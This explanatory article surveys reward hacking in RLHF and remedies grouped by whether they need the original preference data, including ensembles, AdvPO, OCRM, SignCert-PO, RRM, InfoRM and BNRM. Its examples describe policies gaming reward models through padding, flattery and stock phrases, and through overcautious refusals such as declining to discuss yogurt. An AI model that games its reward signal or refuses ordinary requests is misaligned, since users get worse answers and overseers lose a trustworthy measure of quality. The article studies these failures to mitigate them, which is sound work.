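# Mitigating reward-model errors with and without access to the preference training data

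## What goes wrong when a language model is trained against a reward model?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model to give answers that people prefer. Training involves far more answers than people could read, so developers collect a limited set of human comparisons of answers and fit a second model, the reward model, to them. The reward model gives a prompt and answer a single score meant to predict human preference. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the language model, called the policy in this setting, so that its answers score higher.

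A reward model's scores are estimates, and some of them are wrong. During training, the policy tends to move towards answers that the reward model overrates. Its score keeps rising while the true quality of its answers stalls or falls. Researchers call this failure reward hacking or overoptimization. Some remedies need the original human comparisons. Ono, Ackermann and colleagues (2026) point out in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that developers often lack these when they use a third party's reward model. Other remedies use the reward model's weights, its scores, or new answers from the policy.

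### The three steps of training

Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) described the procedure in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, and later experiments have largely kept their version. They used it to turn OpenAI's language model GPT-3 into InstructGPT, which followed instructions much better.

The procedure begins with supervised fine-tuning. Contractors wrote example answers to about 13,000 prompts, and the language model learned to imitate them. The resulting model usually becomes the reference policy, a fixed version that the policy starts from and that developers try to keep it close to.

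Next comes the reward model. Ouyang and colleagues showed contractors between four and nine answers to the same prompt and asked for a ranking, which they split into pairs. A set of prompts, each with a preferred and a rejected answer, makes up the preference data. To turn such pairs into scores, developers assume the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired comparisons. It makes the probability that a person prefers one answer depend only on the difference between two scores:

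P(y⁺ preferred to y⁻) = σ( r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻) )

Here x is the prompt, y⁺ and y⁻ are the preferred and the rejected answer, r is the score, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. A gap of zero means even odds; a gap of 1 means about 73%, and a gap of 3 about 95%. Training looks for the reward-model parameters θ that make the recorded choices most probable, which amounts to minimising the loss

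L(θ) = −E[ log σ( r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻) ) ]

where E stands for the average over the preference data. Only differences enter the loss, so adding the same constant to every score changes nothing.

The score itself usually comes from a language model with a small addition at the end:

r(x, y) = w·h(x, y) + b

The vector h(x, y) holds the features, the last layer's numerical representation of the prompt and answer. The vector w assigns a weight to each feature, the dot means multiplying the two vectors entry by entry and summing the results, and b is a constant. Together, w and b form the reward head, which is a very small part of the network and the only part that several remedies change.

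The last step is reinforcement learning. The policy π generates answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm changes the policy so as to increase

J(π) = E[ r(x, y) ] − β · E[ KL( π(·|x) ‖ π₀(·|x) ) ]

The first average is over prompts x and answers y generated by the policy, and the second is over prompts. The reference policy is π₀, and π(·|x) denotes the policy's probabilities for all possible answers to x. The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence measures how much the policy's probabilities differ from the reference policy's. It is the average of log π(y|x) − log π₀(y|x) over answers from the policy. It equals zero when the policies agree and grows as the policy concentrates on answers that the reference policy would rarely give. The coefficient β controls how strongly this divergence is penalized. This KL penalty is an early and simple remedy for reward hacking.

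Ouyang and colleagues used an algorithm, PPO, that trains an additional network to predict what score to expect. Many recent systems use a simpler family of methods known as GRPO, which samples a group of k answers to one prompt and compares them with each other. In the version that Ono and colleagues use, answer number i has the advantage

Aᵢ = rᵢ − (r₁ + r₂ + … + rₖ)/k

which is its score minus the group's mean score. A positive advantage makes the answer more likely in future and a negative one makes it less likely. The size of the advantage affects how large the change is, but its sign alone fixes the direction, at least when one considers each answer's contribution separately. With a linear reward head the constant b cancels, and the advantage becomes w·(hᵢ − h̄), where h̄ is the mean of the group's feature vectors.

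An error in one answer's score can change how training treats other answers too. Suppose four answers deserve scores of 2, 1, 0 and −1. The mean is 0.5, so training should reinforce the first two and discourage the others. If the reward model mistakenly gives the worst answer a 2, the mean rises to 1.25. Training then reinforces the worst answer and discourages the second-best, even though the second-best was scored correctly. Ono and colleagues assume that such sign flips, in which training pushes an answer in the wrong direction, are a frequent cause of reward hacking.

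### How the measured score and the true score part

Measuring reward hacking requires some access to true quality, and asking people to judge answers throughout training is expensive. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced the people with a reward model of 6 billion parameters and treated its scores as the truth. This "gold" reward model labelled pairs of answers, always marking the one with the higher gold score as preferred. They collected 100,000 of these comparisons, held back a tenth for validation, and used the rest to train smaller "proxy" reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised policies against the proxies and checked the results with the gold model. This design has since become a standard test for remedies for reward hacking.

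They applied two kinds of optimisation. One was PPO, mostly without a KL penalty. The other was best-of-n sampling, which leaves the policy alone, draws n answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. In both cases the proxy score kept climbing, while the gold score rose, levelled off and then fell. With d for the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy, the gold score R followed

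- R(d) = d(α − γd) for best-of-n sampling
- R(d) = d(α − γ log d) for reinforcement learning

where α and γ are constants that the researchers fitted separately for each method. In the best-of-n formula the gold score peaks at d = α/2γ and is back at its starting level at twice that distance. Gao and colleagues chose this formula after seeing data up to n = 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000. Larger proxies had a smaller γ, so their gold scores fell away later. A larger policy had less to gain from the optimisation, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

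Gao and colleagues attribute most of the fall in the gold score to answers unlike those in the reward model's training data, where the link between proxy and gold score weakens. If the proxy score differed from the gold score only by independent, normally distributed noise, the gold score would rise more slowly than the proxy score but would not fall. Choosing answers with high proxy scores would select partly for noise and partly for higher gold scores. With noise as variable as the gold score, half of every gain in the proxy score would be real.

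The experiment is several years old, and its models were small by today's standards. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) returned to the design with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion, and again treated the best achievable gold score as limited by the proxy's quality. It used best-of-n sampling and a calculated approximation to reinforcement learning instead of training a policy.

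Reward hacking also appears with reward models trained on real human preferences. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) trained a 35-billion-parameter model for 200 steps on two tasks and measured quality with outside benchmarks. The reward-model score rose throughout. In clinical counselling, where the reward model reflected psychologists' judgements, the benchmark score peaked at 3.69 and ended at 3.37. In creative writing, it fell from 58.9 to 54.8. By the end, about 60% of the counselling replies began with "Okay", and almost all the stories contained the word "galactic", whatever the prompt.

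### Four sources of error

A reward model can be inaccurate because it was trained on too few comparisons. In the experiments of Gao and colleagues, proxy reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did barely better than chance, and making the proxy larger did little to lower this threshold. Using four times as much data clearly improved the gold score, but training on the same data four times did not.

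More data of the same kind removes this error in principle, but slowly. Aouad and colleagues varied the number of comparisons M from 600 to 300,000 and found that the peak gold score grew roughly in line with √(log M). By that formula alone, 500 times as many comparisons raise the attainable gain by only about 40%. For their smallest proxy, growth in line with log M fitted the results almost equally well, so the exact curve is less certain than the diminishing returns. In their theory, the amount of data also limits how long training remains useful, because the KL divergence a policy can usefully reach grows only with log M.

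Some preference labels are wrong, because people disagree about which answer is better and sometimes misjudge. The contractors who labelled the InstructGPT training data agreed with each other 72.6% of the time. Ouyang and colleagues' reward models correctly predicted the choices of contractors whose labels were in the training data 72.4% of the time, and those of other contractors 69.6% of the time.

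If the errors are random, more comparisons average them out. Aouad and colleagues drew noisy labels from the Bradley-Terry formula, so that 33.6% of them differed from the gold model's ranking, and the peak gold score still grew in much the same way with more data. More comparisons do not remove systematic errors. Labellers may choose an answer that only appears to do what they want, and collecting more such choices would make the reward model more confident in the same mistake. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their design cannot capture this problem, because the gold model's labels are correct by definition. More data also cannot settle a real disagreement between people when the reward model has to express it as one score.

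**Spurious cues.** A reward model may learn to favour a property that correlates with quality but doesn't cause it. Length is the usual example. Informative answers tend to be longer, so a reward model can fit its training data fairly well by favouring long answers, and a policy can then raise its score by padding. Gao and colleagues saw optimised policies write very long answers where a short one would have been better. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) gives flattery of the user's opinions, an authoritative tone and formatting as other examples.

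Refusal can work in the same way. *Which Preferences to Train On?* (2026) describes policies trained with a harmlessness reward model for HH-RLHF, a public preference dataset. When training weighted harmlessness heavily, the policies refused even to discuss the health benefits of yogurt. The reward model gave these refusals high scores, but another reward model not used in training gave them low scores.

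Adding more comparisons does not help if the cue and quality are still correlated in them. Data that separates the two could help, such as pairs in which the longer answer is worse, but someone has to know which cue to look for, and the policy may find another. Baldo and colleagues retrained their reward model on the undesirable behaviours they had discovered during training, but this did not prevent reward hacking.

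The preference data usually consists of answers from the reference policy, so as training changes the policy, the reward model has to score answers that look less and less like those it was trained on. Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, show that this can cause errors even with unlimited data if no setting of the reward model's parameters reproduces human preferences exactly. Training then finds the parameters that fit best on the reference policy's answers, but different parameters would generally fit best on a later policy's answers. Similarly, when a straight line is fitted to part of a curve, more points from that part determine the line more precisely but do not make it fit the rest of the curve.

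If the reward model could represent human preferences exactly, enough data from the reference policy would in principle suffice. Otherwise, the remedy is to collect new comparisons of answers sampled from the current policy, or to reweight the old comparisons to resemble them. Gao and colleagues calculated that, under simplifying assumptions, periodic relabelling would add γ·d·log m to the final gold score if the same total distance d were split into m rounds, with a new reward model for each.

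The four sources of error overlap. For example, drift does more damage when the reward model relies on a spurious cue, because the policy moves towards answers in which the cue is unusually strong. Distinguishing them still matters for choosing a remedy, because the original preference data contains evidence about some of these errors and very little about others.

### Where preference reward models are still in use

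Preference reward models no longer dominate the training of language models as they did in 2022. For mathematics and code, developers now mostly use verifiable rewards, where a program compares the answer with a known solution or runs tests on it. For tasks that no program can check, many use rubrics, which are written lists of criteria that another language model applies to each answer. The Chinese company DeepSeek went furthest. According to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), it dropped conventional reward models, which output a single number, and combined rubrics with a model that reasons about an answer before judging it. This needed only a small set of human annotations. But a rubric covers only what somebody thought to write down, and the reward depends heavily on the quality of the judge, as *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) notes. Baldo and colleagues therefore defend preference models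 for open-ended work such as counselling and fiction, where much of what makes an answer good is hard to list. Other developers mix the approaches. *GLM-5* (2026) describes combining fixed rules with two kinds of reward model, and *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026) describes using verifiable rewards for logic and code and a reasoning reward model for tasks without a checkable answer. That reasoning reward model still learns from pairs of preferred and rejected answers, with a loss much like the Bradley-Terry loss, and includes a penalty for excessive length.

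## What does each kind of remedy need to have at hand?

Anyone who trains a policy against a reward model has the policy and some way to get scores. What else they have depends on where the reward model came from. A company that collected its own comparisons can use all of them. One that downloaded a public reward model has the weights but perhaps not the data, and one that uses an outside service may have only the scores. Surveys tend to sort remedies differently. Wang and colleagues, for example, group them by the mechanism of reward hacking that they interrupt. Sorting by access shows which remedies a given developer can use.

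### What a method may draw on

The fullest form of access is to the preference pairs themselves, which allow a developer to retrain the reward model with a different loss or with more weight on some pairs.

Some methods need only a numerical summary of the pairs. Zhang, Ton and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation*, introduced AdvPO, which trains the policy against the least favourable reward head within a plausible range. To set that range, they pass every answer in the preference data through the reward model and compute

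M = λI + Σ h(x, y) h(x, y)ᵀ

Here h(x, y) is the feature vector, hhᵀ is the matrix of products of every pair of features, and λI is a multiple of the identity matrix that keeps M invertible. M shows which directions in feature space the data covered well and which it covered poorly. Its size depends only on the number of features. With 2,048 features, as in one of the small reward models that Ono and colleagues tested, M has about 4.2 million entries, whether it summarises a thousand comparisons or a million. Preferred and rejected answers enter the sum in the same way, so a developer who had the answers but not the judgements could still compute it. But M fits only one reward model. Retraining changes the features, so the developer then needs the answers again to compute a new M.

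A remedy can also use a trained network in place of the preference data. In *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization*, Dai, Chen and colleagues (2025) gave their reward model a second output that learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in the answers of the preference data. Their method, BSPO, then steers the policy away from tokens that this output gives almost no probability. Once the network is trained, BSPO no longer needs the preference pairs.

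Retraining the reward model requires all of its weights, but other methods need only the reward head and the features of each new answer. One of these, SignCert-PO (Ono and colleagues), reduces the influence of answers whose advantage would change sign after a small change to the head. The reward model computes the features whenever it scores an answer, so someone who runs the model on their own machines can get them with almost no extra computation, but a service that returns only a score does not provide them.

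Several remedies need only scored answers. In *Post-hoc Reward Calibration*, Huang, Qiu and colleagues (2024) estimate how the score varies with length across a batch of scored answers, then subtract that estimate from each score. Their batches ranged from about 6,000 to about 300,000 answers, and the largest took 30 seconds on a single processor. *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (2025) describes Preference As Reward (PAR), which compares an answer's score with the scores of reference answers to the same prompt, so it needs those reference answers and their scores.

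On-policy samples are rarely hard to obtain, because reinforcement learning produces them anyway, but a method may need them in a particular form. SignCert-PO compares several answers to the same prompt, which GRPO already generates. Ono and colleagues derived a variant for algorithms that sample only one answer per prompt.

The reference policy's probabilities matter in two different ways. A KL penalty requires the probability of each new answer under the reference policy, so the developer has to keep that model running during training. Off-policy corrected reward modelling (OCRM), the method of Ackermann and colleagues, instead requires probabilities for the old answers in the preference data. It gives each pair the weight

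π(y⁺|x) π(y⁻|x) / [ π₀(y⁺|x) π₀(y⁻|x) ]

Pairs that the current policy π is relatively likely to produce then count for more. The formula assumes that the reference policy π₀ wrote the answers. Many public datasets mix answers from several models, and the denominator would then need those models' probabilities, which a developer may be unable to obtain.

Finally, a method may need new evidence about quality, such as human comparisons of new answers, judgements from a stronger model, or examples written to expose a known fault. *HARVE* (Liu, Bo and colleagues, 2026) uses such examples to remove from the reward head whatever makes it reward the fault.

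### When the preference data comes in

Developers who receive a finished reward model need to know whether they will ever have to go back to its preference data.

Many methods need the preference data only while the reward model is being trained, so whoever trains it can delete the data afterwards and pass on the model. Ensembles, which are sets of reward models whose disagreement signals uncertainty, work this way. So do two approaches that Huang and colleagues list among earlier work: averaging the weights of several reward models, and giving one model separate heads for length and quality.

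At the other extreme, OCRM retrains the reward model on the weighted pairs at intervals throughout policy training, so the pairs must stay available until the end.

AdvPO lies in between. It uses the preference data after the reward model is trained, but only to compute M. The method uses the inverse of M, which Zhang and colleagues note can be computed in advance. If the makers of a reward model published the inverse with the weights, people using the model for AdvPO would not need the preference data. Ono and colleagues assume that the inverse is unavailable, so they list the training data as a requirement of AdvPO.

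Remedies can be arranged by what they need on a scale from "ante-hoc" to "post-hoc", terms taken from research on explaining AI decisions. Ante-hoc methods change how the reward model is trained or retrain it while the policy is learning. Post-hoc methods keep the reward model fixed and change only how the policy is optimised. SignCert-PO is fully post-hoc, while AdvPO is only partly so because it acts during policy optimisation but depends on the preference data used to train the reward model.

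The scale is useful, but mainly for showing whether a method changes the reward model, not how long the data must remain available. Ensembles and OCRM both count as ante-hoc, although OCRM needs the data throughout policy training and ensembles can discard it before then. BSPO also counts as ante-hoc because it changes the reward model's training, yet its penalty acts during reinforcement learning. Dai and colleagues put the token predictor inside the reward model because this saved memory and barely affected accuracy. A separate language model trained on the same answers could presumably make the same predictions without changing the reward model. Methods such as HARVE, which edit a finished reward model using new examples, have no obvious place on the scale.

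The table sorts methods by when they use the original preference pairs and lists their other requirements separately. All of the methods need scores, and those applied during reinforcement learning also need on-policy samples.

| Method | What it does | When it uses the original pairs | What else it needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble | Trains several reward models and distrusts scores on which they disagree | While building the reward models | Every member at scoring time |
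| Weight averaging | Merges several reward models into one | While building the reward models | Nothing |
| Separate length head | Splits the score into a length part and a quality part | While building the reward model | Nothing |
| BSPO | Penalises tokens that the preference data makes very improbable | While building the reward model | The reward model's token probabilities |
| Laplace approximation | Estimates how uncertain the reward head is | Once more, after the reward model is finished | Reward head and features |
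| AdvPO | Trains against the worst plausible reward head | Once more, unless someone supplies M | Reward head, features, reference answers |
| OCRM | Retrains the reward model on reweighted pairs | Repeatedly, during policy training | All weights; probabilities from the current and reference policies |
| KL penalty | Keeps the policy near the reference policy | Never again | The reference policy's probabilities |
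| SignCert-PO | Reduces the influence of answers with a fragile advantage sign | Never again | Reward head, features, usually several samples per prompt |
| Constrained PPO | Holds the score below a ceiling | Never again | Trial runs to find the ceiling |
| Length penalty | Subtracts a fixed amount per character | Never again | Answer lengths |
| Post-hoc reward calibration | Estimates the effect of length and removes it | Never again | A batch of scored answers |
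| PAR | Turns the score into a probability of beating reference answers | Never again | Scored reference answers |
| HARVE | Removes fault-related directions from the reward head | Never again | Reward head, features, new labelled pairs |
| Sparse-autoencoder correction | Adds a learned correction to the score | Never again | Internal activations, an autoencoder, new labelled pairs |
| Periodic relabelling | Trains a new reward model on the current policy's answers | Never again, though it can include them | New labels for on-policy samples |

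### Where the usual labels mislead

An ensemble of reward models needs the preference data only for training. *RewardUQ* (2026), a comparison of ways to measure a reward model's uncertainty, takes the mean of the members' scores as the estimate and their standard deviation as the uncertainty, so evaluating a new answer requires only the trained members. But a developer with a single finished reward model and no preference pairs cannot turn it into an ensemble. Versions that use less compute, which train several small heads or adapters on a shared network, have the same limitation.

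Combining unrelated public reward models instead would require aligning their scores. The Bradley-Terry loss doesn't change when a constant is added to the scores, so two models could rank every answer identically and still give scores that are far apart, which the standard deviation would register as disagreement. For this reason, the ensembles in RewardUQ are trained with an extra term that pulls scores towards zero, but models that are already trained would have to be aligned in some other way.

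The Laplace approximation misleads in the opposite direction. It comes after training and does not alter the reward model's scores, so it is easy to take for a method that needs only the weights. It places a normal distribution around the finished reward head w, and the inverse of the following matrix determines how wide that distribution is in each direction:

H = Σ σ(mᵢ)(1 − σ(mᵢ)) uᵢuᵢᵀ + λI

For training pair i, uᵢ is the preferred answer's feature vector minus the rejected answer's, and mᵢ = w·uᵢ is the gap between their scores. The factor σ(mᵢ)(1 − σ(mᵢ)) is largest when the gap is zero, so pairs whose answers have similar scores contribute most. Because the sum runs over the training pairs, H cannot be computed without them, as Ono and colleagues point out.

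Even here, one can compute H for a finished reward head without knowing which of the compared answers people chose. Swapping the preferred and rejected answers reverses the signs of uᵢ and mᵢ but leaves each term of the sum unchanged. RewardUQ simplifies the matrix by leaving out the factor in front of uᵢuᵢᵀ. H then no longer depends on the reward head, and new pairs can be added to the sum as they arrive, provided the features stay fixed.

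Liu and colleagues call HARVE "training-free" because it changes the reward head by a direct calculation, with no gradient updates. The calculation still needs pairs of a good answer and a flawed one that resembles it in length and structure, and it uses those pairs in which the reward model prefers the flawed answer. For the 784 pairs on law, policy and compliance, two attorneys drafted or revised the questions and good answers, a language model wrote the flawed versions, and three law students reviewed the results. Liu and colleagues used 236 of these pairs to find the directions and choose the strength of the edit, and kept the rest for testing. HARVE doesn't need the original preference data, while the fine-tuning they compared it with needed more data because it mixed three or five general preference pairs with each new one.

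Methods that work "without retraining the reward model" can still need preference data. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) uses this description for two corrections based on a sparse autoencoder, a network that re-expresses a model's internal activations as a large set of features, few of them active at once. The autoencoder must be trained first, and in these experiments the training text came from HH-RLHF, a preference dataset. The learned correction also needs pairs whose correct order is known, both in their original form and after a change that misleads the reward model without altering the meaning. For the harmlessness experiments, these came from a set of 2,312 human-labelled pairs.

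Even a fully post-hoc method can need outside evidence to choose its settings. Ono and colleagues tried six values for the parameter that controls how cautious SignCert-PO is, and chose among them by win rate under the gold reward model. They tuned the competing methods by the same measure, so the tuning does not favour their own method in this respect. Outside the experiment, a developer would have no gold model and would need some other check on quality to choose the value, such as a small set of new human comparisons.

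## How can the preference data be used to train a better reward model?

A developer who has the preference pairs can correct their labels, build extra comparisons from the same answers, change the loss, or train several reward models. Someone who receives only the finished reward model still gets most of the benefit but cannot repeat or check the work. Some of these methods also produce a reward model that is harder to use than an ordinary one.

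### Correcting the labels

Rereading hundreds of thousands of comparisons to find the wrong ones is impractical, so Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) used reward models to look for them in *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II*. They trained ten reward models on the HH-RLHF data, changing only the order of the training examples. For each pair, they averaged the score gap r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻) across the ten models and called the result the preference strength. It was negative for about 25% of the pairs, meaning that the models on average scored the rejected answer higher, even though they had all been trained on the opposite label.

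To check whether such labels were wrong, they had OpenAI's GPT-4 judge a separate set of pairs. It agreed with the original label for 95.6% of the 500 pairs with the highest preference strength, 54.4% of those near zero, and 16.4% of the 500 with the lowest. One high-strength pair compared a refusal to give out a singer's home address with a reply that gave one. In a pair near zero, both replies to a request for a running routine asked much the same follow-up question.

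Wang and colleagues then split the training data into tenths by preference strength and trained a reward model on each. The two lowest tenths produced reward models that did worse than chance, and the next two produced models at about chance. Reversing the labels in the two lowest tenths made them useful training data. For ambiguous pairs they used label smoothing, which treats each label as probably right instead of certainly right. With m for the score gap, the loss becomes

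L = −E[ (1 − α) log σ(m) + α log(1 − σ(m)) ]

where α is the assumed chance that the label is wrong. Under the ordinary loss, a wider gap always helps. With α = 0.1 the loss is lowest at a gap of about 2.2, where the predicted probability is 90%, and rises again beyond it. Smoothing also helped with the strongest pairs. A reward model trained only on those soon had almost no training loss, but it had learned surface patterns and its loss on other data rose.

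The weakness of the vote is that the models were trained on the same labels they are used to check. If most pairs favour longer answers, the models may learn to do the same and vote against a label that correctly prefers a shorter one. Agreement with GPT-4 does not rule this out, because GPT-4 may have the same bias. The vote also treats genuine minority preferences as mistakes.

Later results for smoothing are mixed. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (Duan, Rong and colleagues, 2026) tested it with two small models and two amounts of data. Accuracy on RewardBench, a public test of whether a reward model picks the better of two answers, rose by 0.9 to 2.4 percentage points in three of the four settings and fell by 3.4 points in the other.

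### Adding answers to other prompts

Label cleaning leaves a spurious cue in place if the cue agrees with most of the labels. Liu, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *RRM*, tried to weaken such cues without identifying them. Their starting point was that both answers in an ordinary pair address the prompt, so a reward model can often pick the winner while ignoring the prompt.

Their robust reward model (RRM) also trains on comparisons that include answers to other prompts. Three rules supply the labels:

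- If both answers belong to the prompt, the human label stands.
- If only one belongs to the prompt, that answer wins.
- If neither does, the result is a tie.

Suppose the preference data contains one pair about boiling an egg and one about the capital of Peru, and in both pairs people preferred an answer with bold type to a plain one. A reward model could fit both labels by favouring bold type. Bringing the two Peru answers into the egg question gives five new comparisons:

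| Comparison for the egg question | Label | Would favouring bold type give this label? |
|---|---|---|
| Bold egg answer, bold Peru answer | Egg answer wins | It would not decide |
| Bold egg answer, plain Peru answer | Egg answer wins | Yes |
| Plain egg answer, bold Peru answer | Egg answer wins | No |
| Plain egg answer, plain Peru answer | Egg answer wins | It would not decide |
| Bold Peru answer, plain Peru answer | Tie | No |

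A reward model that favours bold type would match only one of the five new labels, while one that favours relevance to the question would match all five. The full method uses answers from two other randomly chosen prompts, which gives 14 new comparisons for every original pair.

Liu and colleagues argue that this removes the cue's influence on the preference, but the example shows a gap in that argument. A reward model could check relevance first and then give only relevant answers a bonus for bold type, and it would still fit every label in the table and both original pairs. The new comparisons therefore discourage rewarding the cue in general, but not rewarding it only in relevant answers. The method also assumes that the rejected answer is still an acceptable reply. When the prompt is a harmful request, the second rule can teach the reward model to score a harmful reply above a harmless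 answer to a different question.

The experiment began with Gemma-2-9b-it, a 9-billion-parameter model from Google, and 700,000 pairs from public datasets. Many of the new comparisons were too easy to be worth training on, so Liu and colleagues ran an ordinary reward model on a random half of them and kept those where its predicted probability was off by at least 0.2. This brought the total to 2.4 million pairs. Accuracy on RewardBench rose from 80.61% to 84.15%. Most of the gain came from difficult chat questions, where accuracy rose from 51.54% to 65.57%. Safety also improved, despite the problem with harmful requests, but reasoning fell from 94.58% to 90.62%.

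RRM's effect on a policy was tested with direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a language model on pairs of answers without reinforcement learning. The policy wrote five answers to each prompt, and the reward model chose the best and the worst to form a pair. On the AlpacaEval 2 benchmark, the win rate against GPT-4, adjusted for answer length, was 33.46% with the ordinary reward model and 52.49% with RRM. With ODIN, which has separate heads for length and quality, it was 48.29%. The average answer was 2,416 characters long with the ordinary reward model and 1,723 with RRM.

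The RRM researchers also added an artificial cue, the opening words "Sure, here is the response:", to a tenth of the preferred answers in the training data. In best-of-n sampling, RRM then picked answers with this opening less often than the ordinary reward model did.

Someone who receives the finished RRM gets this robustness without the data. But the version in these experiments takes two answers and predicts which is better, whereas PPO and GRPO need a score for each answer. The same comparisons could train an ordinary reward model, with a target probability of 50% for ties.

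### Restricting what the score can depend on

Other methods change the loss instead of the pairs, so that the reward model relies on less information about each answer. InfoRM, first published in 2024, does this with an information bottleneck. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (Miao, Ding et al., 2025) extended InfoRM and tested it on more models.

InfoRM compresses each prompt and answer into a vector s before scoring it. The network outputs a mean and a standard deviation for every entry of s and draws the entry from the corresponding normal distribution. A small second network g then turns s into the score. Training maximises

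E[ log σ( g(s⁺) − g(s⁻) ) − η · ( KL( p(s|x, y⁺) ‖ N ) + KL( p(s|x, y⁻) ‖ N ) ) ]

The first term is the usual Bradley-Terry objective. In the second, p(s|x, y) is the distribution s is drawn from, and N is a standard normal distribution, the same for every answer. If p(s|x, y) always equalled N, s would contain no information about the answer. The second term penalizes every departure from N, and η sets the strength of the penalty. Training therefore keeps a detail about the answer in s only if it improves the predictions enough to outweigh this.

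InfoRM's bottleneck can still keep a cue such as length. If people usually chose the longer answer, length helps predict their choices, and nothing in the objective singles it out for removal. The bottleneck should work better against details that happen to fit a few training pairs. The accuracy results are consistent with this: InfoRM was usually about as accurate as an ordinary reward model on data like the training data, but 1.2 to 3.8 points better on RewardBench across four language models.

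Miao and colleagues then trained policies with PPO and had GPT-4 compare their answers. With Qwen2.5-7B on prompts that test helpfulness, the InfoRM policy won 71.1% of comparisons against a policy trained with an ordinary reward model and lost 13.4%. On harmlessness, however, an ordinary reward model combined with a KL penalty beat InfoRM without one, winning 37.8% of comparisons and losing 29.7%.

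The compressed vectors can also help detect reward hacking during training. Miao and colleagues collect answers from the reference policy and compute the mean μ and covariance matrix Σ of their vectors. For a new answer they calculate the Mahalanobis distance

D(s) = √( (s − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (s − μ) )

which gives more weight to a deviation in a direction where the reference answers vary little. If the reference vectors are roughly normally distributed, D² follows a chi-squared distribution, which indicates how rarely a reference answer would lie so far out. They flag an answer when that probability is below 1%, and call the share of flagged answers the Mahalanobis outlier probability (MOP).

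During training against an ordinary reward model, MOP stayed low at first and then rose sharply. Answers that GPT-4 had marked as hacked, for example because they were overcautious, off target or repetitive, lay far from the reference answers. A developer can stop training when MOP jumps, or subtract a multiple of D from each score, a penalty that Miao and colleagues call IBL.

None of this requires the preference data. Someone who receives an InfoRM model can compute μ and Σ from the reference policy's own answers, provided they can read the model's internal vectors. When Miao and colleagues used the features of an ordinary reward model instead, the outliers were more scattered and did not reliably correspond to hacked answers.

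The evidence for MOP depends on GPT-4 recognising hacking from a list of known forms, so there is little evidence that MOP detects new ones. MOP is also a poor test of IBL, because IBL penalises the same distance that MOP measures. GPT-4's comparisons are a better test. With Qwen2.5-7B, InfoRM with IBL won 34.8% of harmlessness comparisons against InfoRM alone and lost 19.6%. The difference on helpfulness was small, with 31.5% won and 28.1% lost.

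Duan and colleagues restrict the score in a different way. Their Bayesian non-negative reward model (BNRM) calculates it as

r(x, y) = θ₁Φ₁ + θ₂Φ₂ + … + θ_KΦ_K

where θₖ is how strongly factor k is present in this answer, Φₖ is how much that factor counts in all answers, and neither can be negative. A factor can therefore add to a score but never cancel another factor. The method treats both sets of numbers as uncertain and gives them prior distributions that favour values near zero. Most factors are then inactive in any one answer, and some lose their weight everywhere. Duan and colleagues expect the spurious factors to be among those that disappear. As with InfoRM, a cue that predicts the labels well could survive.

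BNRM reduced the influence of length in tests. On questions where the worse answer was deliberately longer and better formatted, the correlation between length and score was 0.488 for an ordinary reward model and 0.123 for BNRM. With 40,000 training pairs and a 2-billion-parameter model, accuracy on RewardBench was 64.5% for an ordinary reward model, 65.2% for an ensemble, 71.2% for InfoRM and 72.5% for BNRM. BNRM trained on only 1,000 pairs matched an ordinary reward model trained on 20,000. The benefit was much smaller for a reward model that was already strong. Further training with BNRM raised one 8-billion-parameter model from 93.1% to 93.6%.

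The evidence from reinforcement learning is weaker. A Llama-3.1-8B policy trained with BNRM won 49.9% of comparisons with the untrained original and lost 22.4%, with GPT-4.1 as judge. When two human experts compared 50 pairs of answers, the trained policy won 51% and lost 31% on average. These comparisons show that training helped, but not that it helped more than an ordinary reward model would have. On standard benchmarks, some of the policy's scores rose and others fell.

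A trained BNRM gives each answer a single score, so anyone who receives it can use it like any other reward model. Those with access to the weights can also inspect which factors produced a score.

### Training several reward models

An ensemble uses the preference data several times over. If each reward model makes different mistakes, an answer that one of them overrates should stand out because the others disagree. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, compared three ways of combining the scores r₁, …, r_k of k reward models:

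- Mean: r̄ = (r₁ + … + r_k)/k
- Worst case: the smallest of r₁, …, r_k
- Variance-penalised: r̄ − λ · [ (r₁ − r̄)² + … + (r_k − r̄)² ]/k

Suppose five reward models give one answer scores of 1, 1, 1, 1 and 6, and all give a second answer 1.5. Ranking by the mean puts the first answer ahead, 2 to 1.5, because of a single high score. Ranking by the lowest score puts the second ahead, 1.5 to 1. Subtracting λ times the variance from the mean also puts the second ahead. The first answer's scores have a variance of 4, so with λ = 0.5 its penalised score is 0, while the second answer's stays at 1.5.

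Taking the lowest score in an ensemble of reward models makes sense only if the members' scores share a zero point. To encourage this, *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) adds a small penalty on the square of r(x, y⁺) + r(x, y⁻) for each training pair. Subtracting each model's overall average is not enough, because the constant that the Bradley-Terry loss leaves undetermined can differ from prompt to prompt.

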